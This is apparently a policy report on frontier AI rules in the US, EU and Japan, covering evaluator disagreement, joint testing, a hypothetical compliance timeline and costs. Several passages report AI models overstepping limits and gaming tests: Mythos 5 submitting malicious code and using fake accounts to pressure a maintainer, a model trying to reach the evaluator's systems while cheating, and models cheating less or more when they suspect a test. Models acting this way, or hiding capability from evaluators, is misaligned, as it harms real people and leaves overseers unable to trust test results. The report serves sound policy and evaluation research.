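Agents are hard to fit into the current rules, as an incident from 2026 shows. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, The Next Web reported. If nobody was hurt, the three state laws would probably require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but Anthropic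 could argue that the AI Act's research exclusion applies. The federal process does not require developers to report incidents. Anthropic published its account anyway, but another company might have kept a similar event secret without breaking any of these rules.

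## Do different evaluators get comparable results from the same model?

In the few public cases where several evaluators have tested the same model, they mostly agree on whether it is more capable than its predecessor but not on how capable it is. Two competent teams can give the same model very different scores because they allow it different tools, time or numbers of attempts. National institutes have run joint tests since 2024 to learn how much these choices affect results. Findings about a model's behavior are even harder to compare than those about its abilities, because recent models often identify a situation as a likely test.

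### How one model gets two scores

If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 40 hacking exercises every time it tries, a team that allows one attempt per exercise would report about 8 solved. A team that allows ten attempts, and counts an exercise as solved if any of them works, would report about 36, because the model has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

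Both teams' results are valid. The ten-attempt score is a better measure of what a patient attacker could do, at least if failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them, while the one-attempt score better reflects how reliable the model is.

A regulator can't convert one score into the other afterwards, because the calculation assumes that every exercise is equally hard for the model. If the model could always solve 8 of the 40 and never the other 32, both teams would report 20%. A one-attempt score of 20% is therefore compatible with a ten-attempt score between 20% and 89%, and the regulator would need the result of each attempt at each exercise to determine the actual figure.

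The token budget has a similar effect. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so limiting them roughly limits how long it can work. On the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's February 2026 estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities were growing was for a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A team using a different limit could get a different estimate.

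Price can also affect results, because an evaluator with little money might give an expensive model fewer tokens and then underrate it. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost the institute about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Prompts and tools are harder to standardise than budgets. In a hacking test, the model works through a "scaffold", software that lets it run commands, see the results and keep notes. If the scaffold cuts off long results, the model may never see the password it has just found. Good evaluators adjust the instructions and scaffold for each model until its scores stop rising, which is most of what elicitation involves. This takes skill and time, so a score partly reflects how hard the team tried. AISI acknowledged it may have slightly underestimated openly downloadable models because it had not tuned them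 for its tests.

Some tests also require judgment to grade. A hacking exercise can be scored almost automatically by checking whether the model found a hidden string, but a grader has to decide whether a half-helpful answer about fraud counts as a failure. Evaluators often use another model as the grader, and it may be less reliable in Telugu than in English. Human graders also disagree with one another.

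Chance can also make results differ. The Last Ones, a UK AISI simulation, is a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two teams testing an unchanged model could easily have reported these same two figures. A model with a true success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The newer version may well be better, since it also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, but ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement.

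### The joint testing exercises

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led the first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented claims about a text it had been given. Anyone could download the model, so each team could run it without asking Meta. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results, even when the teams were nominally running the same test.

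In the second exercise, published in February 2025, teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

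The effectiveness of safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the automated graders, which did not always agree with human reviewers. Unreliable grading is the worse problem for comparison, because when a model appears less safe in one language, a regulator needs to know whether the model or the grader caused the difference. The institutes concluded that translations needed local context and that human graders needed clearer instructions. A literal translation can make a plausible request for help with a crime sound odd, which changes the test.

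In July 2025 the same nine members published a third exercise, on agents. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The tasks came from public benchmarks, and the models were a mix of open and closed.

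The participants sensibly focused mainly on the method rather than on ranking the models. An agent takes many steps, and a small early difference, such as an error message from a tool, can change the steps that follow. Two runs by the same team can therefore end differently, so a difference between two teams' scores doesn't by itself show that their methods differ.

Singapore and South Korea later ran a two-country exercise, reported in June 2026, to test whether agents leak data while doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved. According to Singapore AISI, agents had struggled with this in the third exercise, sometimes because they did not understand who was allowed to see what. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the scaffold and the scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether that affected the findings.

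This is a better design for the purpose than most joint tests because varying one part at a time lets the teams trace a disagreement to its source. Teams that share everything learn only whether they can follow the same instructions, and they can't tell why their results differ if they share nothing. The method is slow, though, and models may change several times before the institutes finish.

The published lists for the second and third exercises do not name the United States, although Japan AISI counts ten participating countries. The exercises therefore give little evidence on whether CAISI and the AI Office would agree about a model, the question that matters most to an American developer selling in Europe. In December 2025, CAISI hosted other institutes and companies in San Diego to discuss good practice in automated testing (NIST, 2026). Agreement on good practice would help, but it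 can't replace having two teams test the same model and compare results.

### How Britain's institute tests models

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Since it was founded in 2023, it has studied more than 30 advanced systems in work covering chemistry, biology and hacking. It has no power to stop a release. It publishes much of its method, so outsiders can see how test conditions affected the result.

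The institute starts its hacking tests with short exercises, each of which tests a particular skill. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Since real attacks require many skills in sequence, the institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through alone. In its earlier ranges, the builders had left a weakness for the model to find.

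The newest, Zero Energy, has no planted weakness. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though the institute noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that.

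GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The five hours and $50 in many headlines are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

A setup error complicates the result because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the builders intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

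The starting point matters because an attack has two stages, getting in and then taking over. If a model gets in 30% of the time and always takes over once inside, its success rate would be 30% in a test that starts outside and 100% in a test that starts from a foothold. Both scores would be correct for the same model. AISI's result is strong evidence about the second stage and much weaker evidence about the first. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

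Several other conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was watching for intruders, and the range had no cloud systems or real users. But the simpler network also offered fewer ways in, which may have made the attack harder. The institute regards its results as a lower bound.

Setup errors can also lower a score. In an earlier evaluation, AISI accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve. While attempting to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. An evaluator who recorded only the score would have marked the model as unable to do the task and missed this more important behavior.

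### When two evaluators test one model

OpenAI and AISI reached similar conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its risk framework. A model meets that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, and Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

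The private evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, which is closer to the first route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular and AISI both found a large improvement from one model to the next. But GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest test every time and failed every challenge at Irregular's top level. These results are compatible because the tests differ. Both models also did better on Irregular's "hard" challenges than on its "medium" ones, so its labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for the models. A law requiring testing at "expert" or "elite" level would mean little unless it named the test.

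Two governments' findings on the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.2 show the same problem. Japan's institute called the ability of such models to develop attack code "limited". Britain's institute found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and put open models about seven months behind the best closed ones on that test. Both institutes may be right, because writing attack code and working through a network are different skills, but a minister who read only the Japanese result would probably worry less than one who read only the British one.

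Comparisons between models are easier to trust when a single team tests them all. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one of DeepSeek's models answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. If the grading was a little too strict or too lenient, it was probably so for every model, which would not explain a gap that wide. The 94% depends on the bypass method and the questions, so another institute should not expect to get the same figure with its own. These models are now old, and the finding doesn't show how their successors would perform.

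The most detailed comparison between a government and a developer concerns an accident during a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI had internet access switched on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the company's Mythos 5 model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. An evaluator who had kept the internet off would not have seen these actions, and could have reported in good faith that the model stayed within bounds.

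AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published on the same day in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed on why newer models behaved better. The cause might be better training, or the models might have recognised the test. A regulator would need to know which, because only better training gives much reason to expect the same good behaviour in real use.

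### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators can sometimes see it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, but in other cases they may find it only by examining the model's internal activity.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary work, it would be generally suspicious rather than good at recognizing tests. An evaluator therefore also needs the rate in real use to judge how well the model tells the two apart.

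Other measures give very different numbers. Anthropic had an automated investigator read the model's internal activity, and evaluation awareness appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

Cheema objects that the company did not say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found the older Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who relied on the model's statements would have missed nearly all of this awareness.

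Awareness of being tested often makes a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it fits an earlier report, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour.

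The British incident suggests the opposite. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replications of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A model can therefore behave worse when it believes that nothing is real, and evaluators can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to the score. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

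More realistic tests would help, but developers and evaluators would have to keep improving them as models get better at telling tests from real use. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity so that it treats the test as real, then see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models so that they can do this. Altering the activity may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, but it is still much better than trusting good behaviour in a test without checking it.

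### What a certificate could honestly certify

A certificate based on these tests could support claims about what a model did much better than claims about what it cannot do. Another government could rely on the statement "This version broke into this network in 12 of 12 runs, starting from a foothold, with safeguards off" without repeating the work. The statement "This model cannot break into such a network" is weaker, because the evaluator may have set the budget too low or the model may have failed on purpose.

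An evaluator could certify at most that a model did not deceive its operators in particular tests, how often it suspected it was being tested, and whether its behaviour changed when the evaluator suppressed that suspicion. This falls well short of showing that the model will not deceive its operators. Without the two findings about suspicion, a clean result from a model like Mythos 5.2 might show only that it behaves well when it suspects a test.

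Any such certificate would also have to identify the exact version of the model. According to Constantin, AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI later launched the model with tighter safeguards. A foreign regulator deciding whether to allow the public product would need a separate test of its safeguards, and a new capability test once OpenAI changed the model or gave it better tools.

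## What must one company do to release one model under all of them?

A US developer can release one frontier model in the United States, the EU and Japan on the same day with one safety framework, one main set of tests and two write-ups of the results, one public and one confidential for the AI Office. It must also file several short notices, each accepted by only one authority. The work takes about five months because the first filings are due when training begins. The regimes differ most after release. If someone stole the model's weights, the company would have five days under the EU code to tell the AI Office, but it would not have to report the theft to the American states until someone was hurt.

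Tamarack is a hypothetical company based in California, with some engineers in New York and $2 billion in revenue in 2026. It trains its first frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the threshold in the American states. Training runs from Monday 4 January to 2 April 2027, and Tamarack plans to release the model on Wednesday 2 June. It has signed the EU code and takes part in both federal testing processes. The dates are calculated without public holidays and on the assumption that the rules of December 2026 still apply.

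| Date in 2027 | Step | Binding or voluntary | Reusable in other regimes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 4 January | Publish a safety framework (California, New York) | Binding | Yes, including as the core of the EU framework |
| By 4 January in New York, by release in Illinois | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Binding | The facts, but not the form |
| By 18 January | Notify the Commission that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations | Binding | No |
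| By 15 February | Complete the EU framework, and give the AI Office a copy within five business days | Voluntary code | Yes |
| January to April | Run lighter tests during training | Voluntary code | Yes |
| April and May | Evaluate the finished model and reduce its risks (EU) | Binding | Yes, as evidence for the state reports |
| From 19 April | Give the NSA access for up to 30 days, and let CAISI test the model | Voluntary | Hardly, because most results stay private |
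| From 26 April | Give outside evaluators access | Voluntary code | Yes |
| 19 May | Give the model to trusted partners | Voluntary | No |
| By 2 June | Publish a transparency report (three states) | Binding | Yes, one report for all three |
| By 2 June | Send the AI Office a model report | Voluntary code | Partly, as a source for the public report |
| By 5 July, then every three months | Summarise any assessments of risk from in-house use (three states) | Binding | Yes, one summary for all three |
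| Any time | Offer the model to Japan's AI Safety Institute, and answer the Hiroshima questionnaire | Voluntary | The answers, but not necessarily the test |

"Voluntary code" in the table means that Tamarack chose this way of meeting a binding duty in the AI Act. A company that had not signed the code could skip the step but would have to show the AI Office that its own approach was adequate.

### Filings during training

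The American deadlines come first. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with enough planned compute, and it has no grace period for publishing a framework. Tamarack should therefore have its framework online on 4 January, even though training has barely begun.

When Tamarack must file its New York disclosure statement depends on where its engineers work. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current statement. Because some of Tamarack's engineers are in New York, it has to file by 4 January, three days after the act takes effect. If they were all in California, it could wait until shortly before release. A privately held company must name in the statement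 everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. The penalty for filing late is $1,000 a day, which would matter little to a company of this size. Illinois has almost the same form.

If Tamarack notifies the Commission on the last possible day, 18 January, it has until 15 February to complete its EU framework. The code's other deadline, two weeks before release, does not change that date.

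Tamarack can write one framework for all of these authorities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's changes may ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. In the EU version, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Tamarack must also justify its risk tiers and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to release. Tamarack could give the AI Office these forecasts and redact trade secrets from the public copy.

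### Tests and early access

During training, Tamarack runs short automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time the compute used so far doubles. These tests can show early that the model is becoming dangerous. The full evaluation starts when training ends, and the code lets the company reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

The EU evaluation is the natural base for everything else because it covers the most risks. Tamarack can summarise the hacking, weapons and loss-of-control results for the American states, and reuse the description of the evaluation process in its answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. It can't assume that CAISI or the NSA will accept the same results, because both run their own tests.

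Finding outside evaluators also takes time. Tamarack holds a public call for 20 business days in March and gives the chosen evaluators access from 26 April, which leaves them somewhat more than the recommended 20 business days. If it started looking only after training ended, the search would take up most of April, and any delay in signing contracts could postpone the release.

The hardest date to manage is 19 May, when the trusted partners get the model. The NSA's 30 days are counted back from this date, so its access has to begin on 19 April. The states may also regard the partners' access as deployment, which would make the transparency report due two weeks before the public launch. Tamarack could publish the report early, which would reveal its product, or give up the partners' early access. A cautious company would at least plan to finish its main tests by 19 May.

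Japan adds nothing binding to this calendar. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers the company's practices in general, so Tamarack can fill it in at a quiet time and reuse most of the answers for its next model. If Japan turns its working group's outline into law before June, Tamarack may also have to report serious harm and answer the government's questions.

### Release day and afterwards

On 2 June Tamarack publishes a system card containing the information all three states require, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format for Illinois. It sends the longer model report to the AI Office. If that report isn't finished, Tamarack can send an interim version and must complete the full one by 23 June. Tamarack must also complete the technical documentation the EU requires for every general-purpose model, for which the European Commission provides a standard form.

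Tamarack began using the model for its own research on 5 April, so its first quarterly summary of the risks from in-house use could arrive on 5 July, a month after the model's public release. California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

Tamarack must send the AI Office an updated model report by 2 December 2027. By 2 June 2028 it must also assess whether its EU framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. A serious incident or a major change in the model can bring that assessment forward. Each new version of the framework must list the changes and the reasons for them, and Tamarack can largely reuse that list when it publishes a material change in the American states.

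The Illinois framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the company must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days and give the state the report on request. The Senate's version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, would also have required the company to publish a redacted copy of the report.

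### A theft on day 40

On Monday 12 July, 40 days after release, Tamarack's security team discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody has come to harm.

The EU code gives Tamarack until Saturday 17 July to send the AI Office a first report. The three states require nothing yet, because the theft has not hurt anyone. No federal or Japanese AI rule requires a report either. Tamarack would probably call the FBI anyway, and other laws, such as those on data breaches, might apply.

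California could still learn of the theft from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, and whether a theft is enough would depend on the facts.

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 20 July, Tamarack learns that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a hospital in Hamburg. A patient has been seriously injured, and the attack is still going on. The theft has now led to an injury, so the state deadlines begin. None of the three states' definitions requires the injury to happen in the United States.

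| Deadline | Recipient | What Tamarack reports | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | AI Office | The theft of the weights | EU code, 5 days |
| 21 July, 9 a.m. | A suitable public safety authority, such as the Hamburg police | The continuing danger to patients | State laws, 24 hours |
| 22 July | AI Office | The disruption of the hospital, if it is serious and irreversible | EU code, 2 days |
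| 23 July, 9 a.m. | New York's AI office, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | The theft and the injury | State laws, 72 hours |
| 4 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | The theft and the injury | State law, 15 days |
| 4 August | AI Office | The serious harm to the patient | EU code, 15 days |

The AI Office gets the first report. It arrives eight days before anyone knows of an injury if Tamarack reports immediately, or three days before if the company waits for the deadline. California's deadline is last, although the company is based there. Tamarack has little reason to wait until August, because the states require nearly the same information: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved in-house use of the model. The company can send the same page to all three by 23 July.

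The EU reports become more detailed over time. If Tamarack files its first one on 16 July, an update is due by 13 August, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. It's unclear when a theft of weights counts as resolved, since the company can't be sure of recovering every copy. Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant records may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident, so Tamarack needs to keep them from the start.

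Companies may worry that an early report will be used against them. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. But state officials can pass the reports to federal agencies, which could then learn of the theft from California even if Tamarack never contacts them.

Tamarack could be in breach of California law even before the theft becomes reportable. If its framework promised a security measure that it never put in place, the state could seek a penalty for that failure even if no one was hurt.

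### A simple model of the cost

Suppose a full evaluation costs c, there are n regimes, and a share s of the work is common to all of them. If each regime requires a separate evaluation, the total cost is nc. If the developer does the common part once and repeats only the rest, the cost is:

c[s + n(1 − s)]

If four regimes each require an evaluation costing c, and 70% of the work is common to all four, testing separately costs 4c. Doing the common work only once reduces the total to c[0.7 + 4 × 0.3], or 1.9c, a saving of 2.1c. At a hypothetical $3 million per evaluation, the totals would be $12 million and $5.7 million. In general, sharing saves (n − 1)sc, where n is the number of regimes and s is the share of work in common.

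The result depends heavily on s. If only 30% of the work is common, shared testing costs 3.1c, a saving of less than a quarter. If 90% is common, it costs 1.3c. Nobody can look up the right value of s, because two hacking tests that look alike on paper may need different software, settings and staff.

Tamarack's four evaluations might be the one it runs itself for the EU and those run by CAISI, the NSA and Japan's institute. The formula assigns them equal costs, but the NSA tests only hacking, and a government pays for much of its own testing. Only the evaluation for the EU is compulsory. Tamarack would pay 4c if all four regimes required a full evaluation at its expense, but its actual bill would probably be much lower.

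The formula also leaves out time. Four evaluations of four weeks each cost the same whether they run in parallel or one after another, but running them one after another takes 12 weeks longer. The formula doesn't include the cost of agreeing on the common part either, which reduces the saving and could exceed it if the regimes negotiated for long enough. New versions of a model would incur some of the testing costs again.

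The formula also omits a safety benefit of separate testing, because it counts only the money that a shared test saves. If each evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, four fully independent ones have only a 0.16% chance of all missing it. Real evaluators use similar methods and tend to make similar mistakes, so the true benefit would be smaller, but a regulator who accepted a shared test would still give up some of it.

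### What developers publish

Anthropic comes close to using one document for several laws. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet set out such a plan for SB 53. Anthropic uses the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", but keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

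Anthropic has a plausible legal reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its California framework. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so every ambitious promise in that document adds to the company's legal risk. A separate policy lets Anthropic promise more without making each promise enforceable in the same way, but readers then have to check which document contains a particular promise. The voluntary policy still has some legal weight, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

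OpenAI and Google had general safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and neither had to write its framework for a single regulator. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with the EU code, measure by measure, including how each company decides whether to release a model and who is responsible for risk. The comparison suggests that a company can reuse much of one policy under another regime, though it still has to fill any gaps, such as the forecasts the code requires.

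The institute's comparison covers eight developers. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. California's legislature had similarly found in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough.

When they release a model, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards and Google publishes model cards. All three states accept either kind of card in place of a separate transparency report. Outsiders can't tell how closely these cards match the reports the companies send to the AI Office, because those reports are confidential.

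Meta, which has released open-weight models, did not sign the EU code but has its own Frontier AI Framework. It could start with that framework to show the AI Office how it complies, then add anything in the code that the framework doesn't cover.

If Tamarack had released its model with open weights, the Hamburg criminals would not have needed to steal it. The states' clause on stolen weights covers only unauthorised access, and one injured patient is far below their threshold for a catastrophe. Tamarack might therefore not have to report the same attack to the states, but the EU code would still require a report because the patient was seriously harmed.

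### A small firm that builds on the model

Suppose a 20-person company sells a bookkeeping assistant that runs on Tamarack's model. If it only pays for access, it has none of the frontier duties in the calendar. Most of its work is checking that the assistant handles accounts correctly and protects customers' data, which Tamarack's safety tests don't show.

Fine-tuning the model would rarely change this. Under the EU's one-third rule, the small firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than about 10²⁶ operations, which happens to equal the American state threshold. The state laws count the original training toward a model's compute, but they define a frontier developer by the compute that the company itself uses or intends to use. A firm that fine-tuned with 10²² operations would be at one ten-thousandth of both limits.

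Even if the firm used more than 10²⁶ operations, it would be too small to need the safety framework and risk summaries that the American states require of large developers. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways and says they may be exempt from some reporting. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that transparency requirements should apply only to the largest developers, to avoid burdening start-ups.

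The firm's use of the model can matter more than its compute. If the firm turned the bookkeeping assistant into a tool that decides who gets a loan, the EU's rules for high-risk systems would apply from December 2027. The firm would then need a conformity assessment for the tool, which Tamarack's model report would not replace.

Tamarack will probably pass some work on by contract, and may require the firm to report misuse quickly. The states' deadlines start only when Tamarack learns of an incident, so a firm that waited a month to report misuse could delay the warning to the authorities by a month. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's Governor Hochul wrote that a developer's incident report on a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

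The small firm should ask for information in return. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories promise to keep up-to-date documentation for the general-purpose models they distribute in the EU. The firm can use that documentation to learn the model's known limits, then test its own additions. It might check whether a fraudulent invoice can trick the bookkeeping assistant into sending a payment, particularly if customers have given the assistant access to their bank accounts.

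## Does a patchwork of rules do more harm than good?

Complying with separate safety rules costs the largest developers little compared with what they spend on a frontier model. The best data on late releases in Europe suggest that the cause is data protection law, not safety evaluation rules. Start-ups probably suffer more, though mostly from AI and digital rules in general. The claimed benefits of a patchwork are no better documented than the harms. Different evaluators find different problems in the same model, but a single set of rules could also require several evaluators.

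### What compliance costs

The most direct estimate of compliance costs for frontier models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The group, which advocated strict rules, based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It counted only work beyond what developers already did: five more people working on internal evaluation for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

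| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Extra cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

If four regimes each required all of this work separately, checking a 10²⁶ model would cost about €5.7 million, or just under 0.3% of the investment.

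These are forecasts for a draft that changed before it became law. The €410,000 estimate for an outside evaluation of the largest model looks low now that Britain's AI Security Institute has spent five months building a single test network. The estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting. But even at ten times the forecast, compliance would cost less than 1% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

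Reporting duties seem cheaper still. The US Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule under President Biden's executive order and expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that three industry groups called this a significant underestimate. He then asked three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work. Their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, with one below the official figure. At roughly $100 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, even 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000.

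General AI rules look far more expensive, because they cover products that cost much less to build than a frontier model. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. The 0.07% estimate is also for the AI Act but, unlike the 17% estimate, is about frontier models. Critics of the Act can therefore quote the higher figure and supporters the lower one.

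None of these studies measures fragmentation itself. The closest is a Canadian one, *SCITUS* (2026), which used data from ten public bodies and five companies that each faced rules from several jurisdictions. Complying separately with the rules of about four jurisdictions took 192 to 256 hours per AI system. Between 60% and 70% of the content in the resulting documents overlapped, and organisations still missed an average of 15% of the requirements.

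The missed requirements are more worrying because they suggest that a patchwork can make companies less compliant as well as busier. But the sample is small, the systems were ordinary, and the study promotes its own unified framework. A frontier developer with a large legal department might miss far fewer requirements.

These costs may fall. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. Duplicated paperwork would then matter less, although a regulator would have to decide how far to trust a report written by the developer's own model.

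### Late and missing products in Europe

Technology companies increasingly name EU regulation as the main reason they launch products late in Europe or not at all, according to Euronews (2026). GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tested that claim on 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

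GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law and its limits on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the cases. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

GovAI had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and a company may blame a regulator when its product wasn't ready. The data also end about two months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so they don't measure the effect of its new powers.

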